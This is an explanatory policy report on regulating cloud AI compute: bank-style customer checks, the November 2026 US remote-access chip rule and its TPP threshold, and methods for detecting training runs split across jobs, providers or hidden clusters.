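US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people who own corporate customers, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud compute copies most of these requirements. It differs from the banking rules most in whom it covers and what prompts a report.

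| | US banks | Egan and Heim's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who faces identity checks | Customers in general | Customers near or above a compute threshold |
| Reports triggered by size alone | Cash transactions above $10,000 in a day | None, though an unusually large request is a warning sign |
| Reports triggered by suspicion | Suspicious activity | Customers who match a high-risk profile |
| Government body in charge | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit | A new team in the Commerce Department |
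| International standards | 40 recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body | Not yet agreed |

Regulators did not enforce the banking reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported, by splitting large deposits across several days or accounts so that no day's total passed $10,000. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

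Egan and Heim expected developers to try to evade the rules by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold. They wanted providers to look for one company posing as several customers and to share information with each other, although US competition law may restrict that sharing. Verifying ownership helps because a provider can connect two accounts with different names but the same beneficial owner much more easily than two accounts that share only a pattern of use.

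Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, have been another weakness. Starting in January 2024, a FinCEN rule required companies registered in the US to report the people who control them, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US. A cloud provider trying to confirm who owned a new Delaware company would therefore get less help from the government than Egan and Heim had reason to expect.

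Financial crime compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expected their scheme to cost far less because it would affect few customers and providers. Their argument still looks sound, even though tens of models may now have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training at that level takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A provider could therefore spend thousands of dollars checking the customer without adding noticeably to the price.

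### The American rules that did not take effect

The US government's first attempt was much broader. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to carry out attacks.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended this plan to AI training. Heim and Egan (2023) report in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that the order required the department to propose rules under which US providers would report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The order's 10^26 threshold also applied to these reports. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to identify their customers,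 which would have exposed one layer of the arrangement in the Singapore example.

The Commerce Department published a proposal in January 2024 that combined the identity checks with the training reports. Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere with looser checks. These objections were stronger than they would have been against Egan and Heim's scheme, because the proposal covered ordinary foreign customers as well as those renting thousands of AI chips. It did so because a hacker can do a lot of damage from one cheap server. But checking the identity of a customer who spends $20 a month on a small website could cost the provider more than it earned from that customer.

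The department never turned the proposal into a final rule. The instruction to collect training reports lapsed with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. CNAS thought providers probably collected some information about their largest customers, but considered this a poor substitute for a formal system.

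### Export controls and the cloud

Meanwhile the US was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent one in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

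Heim and Egan argued in 2023 against closing the gap with a ban on whole countries. They pointed out that the seller of a chip has little control over who uses it, or for what, once it has left the US, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut off access at any time. They feared that a broad ban would drive customers from American providers to less regulated competitors and give China more reason to develop its own chips. They preferred to deny large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List and monitor everyone else. If a serious danger emerged, the government could quickly extend the restrictions.

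This argument works best when an American company runs the data center. If a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them to a Chinese developer, the American government has no billing records to consult and nobody it can easily order to cut off access. Heim and Egan recommended working with other governments because strict American rules could otherwise send customers abroad.

Congress considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill from April 2025. The bill would let the government apply export controls to remote use of American technology after finding that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security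 Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The Senate version, according to congress.wiki, covers access from outside the US by a "foreign person of concern" through a cloud service. Both versions were still bills on 25 June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action published its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Neither is mainly about the size of training runs. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, so cloud providers' duties would depend on the rules BIS then wrote.

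BIS had also begun to use chip exports to impose customer checks. In January 2026 it agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. The Federal Register text requires exporters to certify that the buyer has shown that its security procedures are sufficient. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the conditions extend to the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. A Chinese data center that wanted these chips would therefore have to screen its own customers.

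### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a much broader rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Commerce issued it as an "interim final rule", so it applied before the public could comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

The rule's text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

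BIS still doesn't treat renting out a chip as an export. Under the rule, however, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which contains more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea.

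Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip speed. The law firm says the threshold can apply across "linked data centers", which are networked sites that share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as if they were a single facility. A provider that gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites would exceed the threshold, although neither site would exceed it alone.

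This test suits training fairly well, because chips that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data. A provider could still divide its Chinese business among unlinked sites. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would provide 7,000 chips, and each site would be below the threshold. A customer could not easily use them to train one large model, but it could run inference or separate smaller jobs on them. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites count as linked, and whether to separate the compute they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

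The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center first serves Japanese customers and later provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese one, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a licence. A licence could also become necessary without any change in the cluster if a Chinese company bought one of the Japanese customers. A provider that checked ownership only when it opened the account might not notice the acquisition.

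Data centers that were already providing this much compute to the listed companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder for them to buy their next generation of chips. BIS will judge applications case by case.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. Applying this exemption requires knowing what the chips are doing. A social media company could rent 5,000 GPUs for ranking videos and use half of them to train a language model. The job records would show the same user, account and type of machine for both. Recommenders also have to be trained, so a classifier that only distinguishes training from inference would not show whether the exemption applies.

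Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the US are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The rule also formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that the government never enforced.

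### Who counts as a Chinese customer

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This is the closest equivalent in US law to Egan and Heim's ownership checks. In the example at the start of this section, dkim's employer is in Singapore but its ultimate parent is in Shanghai, so the rule would treat the employer as a Chinese customer.

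Other cases are less clear. A Chinese investor might own 30% of a Singapore company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. That stake alone would not trigger a licence requirement, but the data center operator would have to know about the investor and might have to work out whether the stake gave the investor effective control.

News coverage of the rule shows how hard it can be to tell which country a customer belongs to. US officials have been examining Megaspeed, a large buyer of NVIDIA chips, over suspicions about where the chips went. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson, another reporter writing on the same day, calls it Chinese. A data center would need to settle the question before supplying the company with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

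The operator also can't avoid the rule by not asking or by deliberately ignoring warning signs, because US export law counts a person as having "knowledge" of a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable. How much an operator must do to discover a hidden owner probably won't be clear until BIS enforces the rule.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in practice

To calculate a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

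989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The threshold is therefore equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 machines with eight GPUs each. With NVIDIA's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it takes only about 333 chips.

BIS chose a unit, TPP, that is convenient for inspectors. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits. TPP also depends on a chip's peak speed, not on how efficiently anyone uses it. An inspector therefore only has to count chips and look up their ratings, without guessing the precision and efficiency, as unreliable FLOP estimates require.

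But TPP has no time in it. To find out how much training 758 H100s could do, one has to choose a period and a utilisation. Over 90 days at 40%, they would perform:

758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one fortieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A customer that kept the chips would reach 10^25 after about 13 months and 10^26 after about ten and a half years. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take four years. A company that stayed just below the limit could still train a useful model, but it would struggle to keep up with developers who use tens of thousands of chips.

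The table shows how the licence requirement differs from a limit on training. It assumes that the data center is in Norway, that each customer is the only one there, and that utilisation is 40%.

| Customer's headquarters | Chips and time | Training compute | Does the remote-access rule require a licence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 750 H100s for a year | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| China | 10,000 H100s for a day | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
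| France | 30,000 H100s for 100 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | No |

The Chinese customer with 10,000 chips does less than a twentieth as much training as the one with 750 chips, yet only the larger rental needs a licence. The French customer uses more compute than either and passes the threshold in the state laws, but the rule doesn't cover it because of its nationality. The rule limits how much computing power certain companies can have at one time, not how large a model anybody may train.

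The threshold may also apply to several customers combined. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to compute provided to "companies", while Wiley's refers to "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put the data center over the limit if BIS adds up the compute of all the listed companies at a site, but not if it counts each company separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how it is added up to be important subjects for public comments.

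This part of the rule does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States. A chip that an American company sells to a data center in Virginia never leaves the country, so there is no export to license. BIS also says the rule targets computing power in foreign data centers. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud access without fully reversing it. This fits the view that American providers are easier to monitor, but no law yet requires them to do the monitoring.

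### What schedulers could add

When a customer rents whole machines for a fixed period, the contract specifies the number of chips, and the data center can calculate their TPP without job records. On a shared cluster, a customer may have no fixed number of chips. It might use 200 GPUs on Monday and 1,200 on Tuesday from a pool of 10,000. The scheduler's records would be the best evidence of how many chips the customer had at once.

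An auditor would take all the jobs charged to the customer's accounts, find the moment they used the most chips, and multiply the number of each type of chip by its TPP. The 1,200 H100s on Tuesday come to 19 million, well over the threshold, even if the customer released them an hour later. GPU-hours would hide this peak because they add up usage over time. Slurm's records contain what the auditor needs, as long as the cluster tracks GPUs and keeps records of individual jobs.

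Scheduler records do not contain the customer's nationality, so somebody has to maintain a list that links each account to a legal entity, its ultimate parent and the parent's headquarters location, and update it whenever ownership changes. The provider could then group Chinese customers' accounts and limit their combined chip use. Schedulers handle such limits easily. Maintaining the list is likely to take the most work, because people have to compile it from contracts, company registries and interviews.

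If the tenant runs its own scheduler on rented machines, even a good customer list identifies only the tenant. The tenant could let a third company use its account, and the provider would see the same user names and the same kinds of jobs as before. A tenant that answered Egan and Heim's questions about subletting honestly would disclose this. If it lied, the only traces might be in payments, network addresses or the behaviour of the jobs.

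### Reactions to the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it had not written the rule, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must still interpret the rule, decide on licences and enforce it.

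China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Under the rule, BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or sanctions on companies there. Egan and Heim had imagined international cooperation more like that among financial regulators, who agree on common standards and publish lists of countries that fail to meet them.

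Lawyers may dispute the rule's treatment of past projects as much as its requirements. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Many operators would have relied on BIS's statements from 2009 and 2014 that such access was not an export. The firm urges data centers, cloud companies and chip designers to review their customer checks and contracts, and to consider raising objections during the comment period.

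### Does anyone have to report a large training run?

No country appears to require cloud providers to report large training runs as such. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning the provider of the model rather than of the chips.

California's SB 1047 bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask about the customer's purpose, and keep records for the state's attorney general. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, puts its duties on developers rather than compute suppliers.

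The November 2026 rule will give the US government some information about large customers, because a data center applying for a licence has to explain whom it wants to serve. This information will cover only planned access to chips by companies from the listed countries. The government will not learn how many jobs a customer later runs, how much compute those jobs use or whether any of them trains a model.

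Heim and Egan suggested a much lighter duty in 2023. American cloud providers would tell the Commerce Department twice a year how much AI compute customers in each region had contracted for, including customers below the threshold. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts could be a sign that developers were splitting up large projects, or moving minor work to the cloud to free their own chips for training. Providers could produce these totals from their billing records without naming customers.

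## Detecting a training run split into smaller jobs

Compute structuring means splitting or reshaping computation so that no part of it triggers a threshold. The name comes from the crime of splitting up bank deposits, described in the previous section. Investigators have one advantage with compute, because ten small jobs produce one large model only if partly trained weights or regular weight updates pass between them, whereas ten deposits of $9,000 add up to $90,000 even if nothing connects them.

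Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, group the possibilities into three categories:

- jobs in sequence, where each job continues from the weights that the previous one saved, perhaps under another account or at another provider
- jobs in parallel, where several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model on different data and combine the results from time to time
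- disguise, where a training job imitates something else, such as inference or a weather simulation

They consider running the jobs one after another the simplest case, because the training itself hardly changes. Honest developers also train this way, like the engineer whose run continued in a new job every 14 days. A provider therefore needs a way to link jobs from the same run even if none of its customers cheat.

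### Three tests for a single job

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for cloud providers. The first classifies individual jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the rate at which its machines can exchange data with fixed thresholds. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". If a job reaches none, the provider can ignore it.

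The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs may later turn out to be parts of one run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. At 40% utilisation, that is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. To stay below this limit, a developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred jobs, and the tests of speed and bandwidth might still flag them.

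Seferis and Fist would set the bandwidth limit near the speed of the fastest connections between GPUs. Large AI clusters generally have such connections, whatever their customers use them for. If the provider measures the network's capacity rather than the data a job sends, this test alone would flag most jobs on those clusters as possible training.

They argue that a developer can disguise training only by adding activity, such as fake traffic or pointless calculations, and can't remove the computation that training needs. This is convincing for the test of total operations but less so for the other two tests, because a developer can train more slowly and newer training methods need much less bandwidth. The telemetry classifiers described earlier would be a useful addition because they check for the pattern of training, not just its size.

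### How slow is slow enough?

The speed limit depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months training a model, and note that 100 days is more typical. They consider the system "effectively safe" if avoiding detection would make training take three years or more, because competitors will have moved ahead by then.

Three years is 94.6 million seconds, so for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP the limit would be:

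10^26 ÷ 94.6 million ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The limit is therefore equal to some 2,700 H100s.

| Time taken to reach 10^26 FLOP | H100s needed at 40% utilisation |
| --- | --- |
| 100 days | 29,000 |
| 18 months | 5,300 |
| 3 years | 2,700 |
| 4 years | 2,000 |

The algorithm uses a job's "theoretical" operations. If that means operations at the chips' peak speed, about 1,070 H100s would reach the limit, so a regulator would have to specify which figure providers should use.

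Is three years the right period? Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from the research group Epoch AI for the longest training run that makes sense:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is in years, and the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. If these three quantities grow quickly, a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods and a bigger budget, will overtake one who started a very long run. At current rates (a factor of 1.37 a year for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending), T is about four and a half months. Rahman also tried much lower rates, of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, to represent a world where a treaty restricts AI development, and T was then about two years.

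Both figures are below three years, which supports Seferis and Fist's choice. But the formula describes a developer competing with others. A government that wanted a particular capability for its own use might be content to wait, especially if a treaty had stopped everyone else.

A regulator would also have to lower the limit regularly. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 2,700 H100s to 900 after one year, 300 after two and 100 after three to keep catching models of the same ability.

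Even 2,700 H100s is not many now. Renting them for a year costs about $47 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) reported in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that the GPU clouds they rated most highly had booked nearly $400 billion of future business since late March, about 8,500 times that amount. A few very large contracts may account for most of that money, but the speed test would probably still flag many companies that only run inference. Seferis and Fist would accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous training run, and they assume that few companies are large enough to need inspecting.

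### Adding up jobs

The second algorithm works on one customer at a time. The provider lists all of the customer's jobs that could be training, then looks at every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest. For each period, it makes three calculations:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
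3. It adds up combinations of the two, such as two parallel jobs followed by a third.

If the combined compute reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches the limit, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose a customer runs three jobs at once, on 900, 900 and 1,000 H100s. None reaches the speed limit alone. After about a month, each passes 10^24 FLOP and goes on the list. If the jobs have been exchanging a lot of data, the provider treats them as one job on 2,800 H100s, which is over the limit. If they haven't, the provider counts them separately.

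The algorithm doesn't require any evidence that sequential jobs are connected. A company that ran a hundred unrelated experiments of 10^24 FLOP, one after another, would look the same as a company that trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP. A large AI developer could easily run that many experiments, since final training runs account for only a minority of research compute.

A provider could try to reduce these false alarms by looking for the file of weights that each job saves for the next one to load, but that file isn't unusually large for an AI cluster. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The model's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about 62 terabytes at four bytes each, and customers routinely copy datasets of that size. If both jobs run on the same cluster, the weights may never leave its shared storage. In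 most cases the provider would probably learn more by asking the customer what the jobs were for.

Checking every combination of jobs could also take too long, since forty jobs can form more than a trillion combinations. A provider would do better to first add up the compute used by all of a customer's possible training jobs, and examine the details only if the total is high enough to matter.

### Why providers would have to pool their reports

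Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they did not test the algorithms on real or simulated job records. So nobody knows what share of split runs the algorithms would catch or how many innocent customers they would flag.

The argument depends on five assumptions. The first three are that providers can measure the necessary facts about each job, verify who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Heim and colleagues found that providers largely measure these facts already. The other two are that developers will not wait many years for a model, and that fewer than ten cloud providers can train a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

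This last assumption makes the others much easier to satisfy, because ten companies can share information more easily than hundreds. But in November 2025 Nanos and colleagues were tracking 209 GPU clouds, and the 84 they rated made up about 95% of the market by volume.

The figures measure different things. Nanos and colleagues counted every kind of GPU cloud, and many of the 209 could not train a frontier model, so Seferis and Fist may be right that fewer than ten could. But they are trying to detect split runs, and a provider needs room for only one part of each one. A detection system that included only the ten largest providers would miss jobs at all the others. Seferis and Fist write that the precise number is not significant. That seems true of the arithmetic, but having more providers would probably make it harder to get companies in many countries to report.

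A scheduler has records only of the jobs on its own cluster. If the three jobs in the example ran at three different providers, each provider would see a medium-sized customer and have no reason to act. To detect the split, somebody has to collect the reports from all the providers and run the second algorithm on them together.

Each report would need to include the customer, the number and type of chips, the start and end times, the estimated compute, and how much data the job exchanged with outside addresses. Total compute alone would not be enough. In June 2025, Moon and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, modelled the regulator and the developer as opponents in a game and similarly found gaps in monitoring that counts only FLOP.

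Seferis and Fist suggest that providers replace customers' names with identification numbers. Each customer must have the same number at every provider, or the three jobs will seem to belong to three different customers. The number would have to come from identity and ownership checks like those in the previous section, so the pool can be no more reliable than those checks. A developer whose shell companies passed them under different owners would defeat the second algorithm, because it never compares one customer's jobs with another's.

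Traffic records could partly fill this gap. If a job at one provider keeps exchanging data with a job at another, the two may belong together even if the accounts are under different names. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that providers might detect parallel jobs by monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which internet addresses. They add that this will be difficult unless providers share what they know. A provider can see that a job is sending data to a competitor's address, but only the competitor can tell what is running there. A later section covers ways to match such records without revealing who the customers are.

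A much simpler pool could hold only the twice-yearly regional totals that Heim and Egan proposed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. These totals are too coarse to connect particular jobs, but a regulator could use them to decide where to ask for more detail.

The main obstacle to a full pool is political. Seferis and Fist expect that the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure and an international body to run it, though they think providers might start sharing information voluntarily. The pool would also have to include companies that train on their own chips. Otherwise a developer could do most of a run in its own data center and rent compute for the rest, and the pool would contain only the rented part.

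### Training with less traffic

The algorithm finds parallel jobs from the data they exchange. In ordinary training with several copies of a model, the copies combine their results after every step, so jobs at two sites would need an extremely fast connection. Seferis and Fist would estimate the traffic by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, then set the limit a few orders of magnitude lower to be safe.

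Newer methods need far less traffic. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, and each continues from the result. According to Kryś and colleagues, such methods often reduce synchronisation by a factor of about 500. Developers can also compress what they send, mainly by leaving out the less important changes.

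The table shows what this means for someone watching the network. It assumes a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each and a training step every five seconds.

| How the sites combine their results | Average traffic sent by each site |
| --- | --- |
| After every step | 1,300 gigabits per second |
| After every 500 steps | 2.6 gigabits per second |
| After every 500 steps, with data compressed 146-fold | 18 megabits per second |

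Nobody has shown that both savings would work together at this size, so the last row is only an illustration. But 18 megabits per second is less than a third of the average upload speed of an American internet connection, which Rahman puts at 57 megabits per second. Over 100 days, the site would send about 19 terabytes, which is less than the size of the training text.

Seferis and Fist knew about these methods but still expected detection to work, for several reasons. They argued that even with 1,000 times less communication, a frontier model would produce a large and noticeable amount of traffic. That is true if developers only make exchanges less frequent, which in this example would still use more than a gigabit per second, but not if strong compression also works. They also expected the exchanges to happen at regular intervals, which would make them easy to recognise. Kryś and colleagues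 respond that developers can vary the timing. In INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so a monitor would have few exchanges in which to find a pattern.

They also argued that a training job should have no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so a provider could treat any such traffic as suspicious. This rule is no longer safe, because honest companies also train across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Companies do this because enough electricity is hard to obtain in one place. The largest training runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one company coordinates many sites, and "decentralised" when many contributors train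 a model with no central coordinator.

Record keeping is easier when one company coordinates the sites, because it knows which jobs belong to the run and a regulator can require it to add up their compute. In a fully decentralised run, participants could join and leave without anyone's approval, and there might be no company to ask and no single machine that could be switched off to stop the run. No training project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but some aimed to be.

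### How far these methods have come

As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, according to Rahman. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its contributors trained it over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1/20 of the EU threshold, 1/200 of the American threshold and 1/80 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Companies have trained larger models across several data centers, but they may have used much faster connections.

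Covenant-72B is still strong evidence that the methods work beyond small experiments. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing and the rest waiting for communication. The contributors compressed their updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, after training on much less text. Seferis and Fist doubted that the methods would scale, based on experiments with models of up to one billion parameters. The largest model is now about seventy times that size, so their doubts look weaker, although a run at the American threshold would need 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

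Communicating less often reduces the quality of the trained model. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters over slow connections. When the sites synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, utilisation rose from 36% to 85%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17, which would be a serious loss of quality. Infrequent synchronisation seems to harm larger models less, so the result may overstate the loss at the model sizes that matter to regulators.

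Seferis and Fist concede that their algorithm would miss a run in which a developer trained the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model almost independently and joined them at the end, because the jobs would exchange almost no data until the run was nearly over. Researchers have tried this only with models far smaller than those at the frontier. If it worked at frontier scale, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need attestation from the hardware itself.

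Ansari describes a more general objection from the researcher Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic. This objection goes further than the evidence supports. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. A developer still has to buy or rent thousands of them.

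### Clusters that nobody has registered

Pooling reports works only for clusters the regulator knows about. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined what would happen if a developer bought its own chips and spread them over many small, secret sites. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any "covered chip cluster", which originally meant one with more computing power than 16 H100s.

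No government has adopted this limit, and it is extremely low. Executive Order 14110, now rescinded, required reports only on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A developer hiding a large run from the EU or California today would not need to keep its sites small, because neither requires developers to register clusters.

Rahman built a simulator that estimates how good a model would be if a developer trained it across sites below MIRI's limit, using ordinary internet connections and taking up to two years. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million, roughly three times as much as for a single cluster. The hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion.

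The resulting models would be worse than usual for the amount of compute used. Each site could hold only a fairly small model, so the developer would have to train that model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single, well-planned cluster. The developer would have crossed the American threshold to get a model that somebody else could legally train without reaching it.

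These figures are uncertain, particularly the higher ones. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on without repeating it. But training methods are improving, and Covenant-72B did better than the simulator's original settings predicted.

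MIRI changed its definition of a covered cluster because of this work. Under both versions, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any home or ordinary business connection. In the earlier example, sites that synchronised after every step would far exceed this limit, while sites that synchronised every 500 steps would fall below it. The second group would still count as one cluster because they work together, but an inspector who found one site would have to prove that it was working with others. The US rule on "linked data centers" could raise a similar problem.

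MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory. A cluster is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use, which is the amount in 16 H100s. Without this limit, a site could use chips with a lot of memory for their speed to hold a much larger model than MIRI intended while staying below the computing limit.

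In its April announcement, MIRI estimated that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. In the full paper a month later, Rahman kept the fivefold increase in sites but put the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The cost estimates may differ because they are for models of different sizes, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

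Rahman considers the burden on other people low, because ordinary research machines and older eight-GPU servers have much less than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That assessment is already becoming outdated, because a single server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips exceeds both the computing and memory limits. A small company that bought one would have to register it.

Rahman also rated several other ways to detect or prevent hidden training:

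| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against governments | Burden on others | Recommended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
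| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not test results. The low rating for traffic monitoring is a problem for any plan to find parallel jobs by watching their connections. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see only how much data a site sends and where, and a developer can route the data through other servers. Cloud providers have an advantage because they also know how many chips each job uses. They can focus on the traffic of a few hundred large customers instead of searching millions of internet connections for a hidden site.

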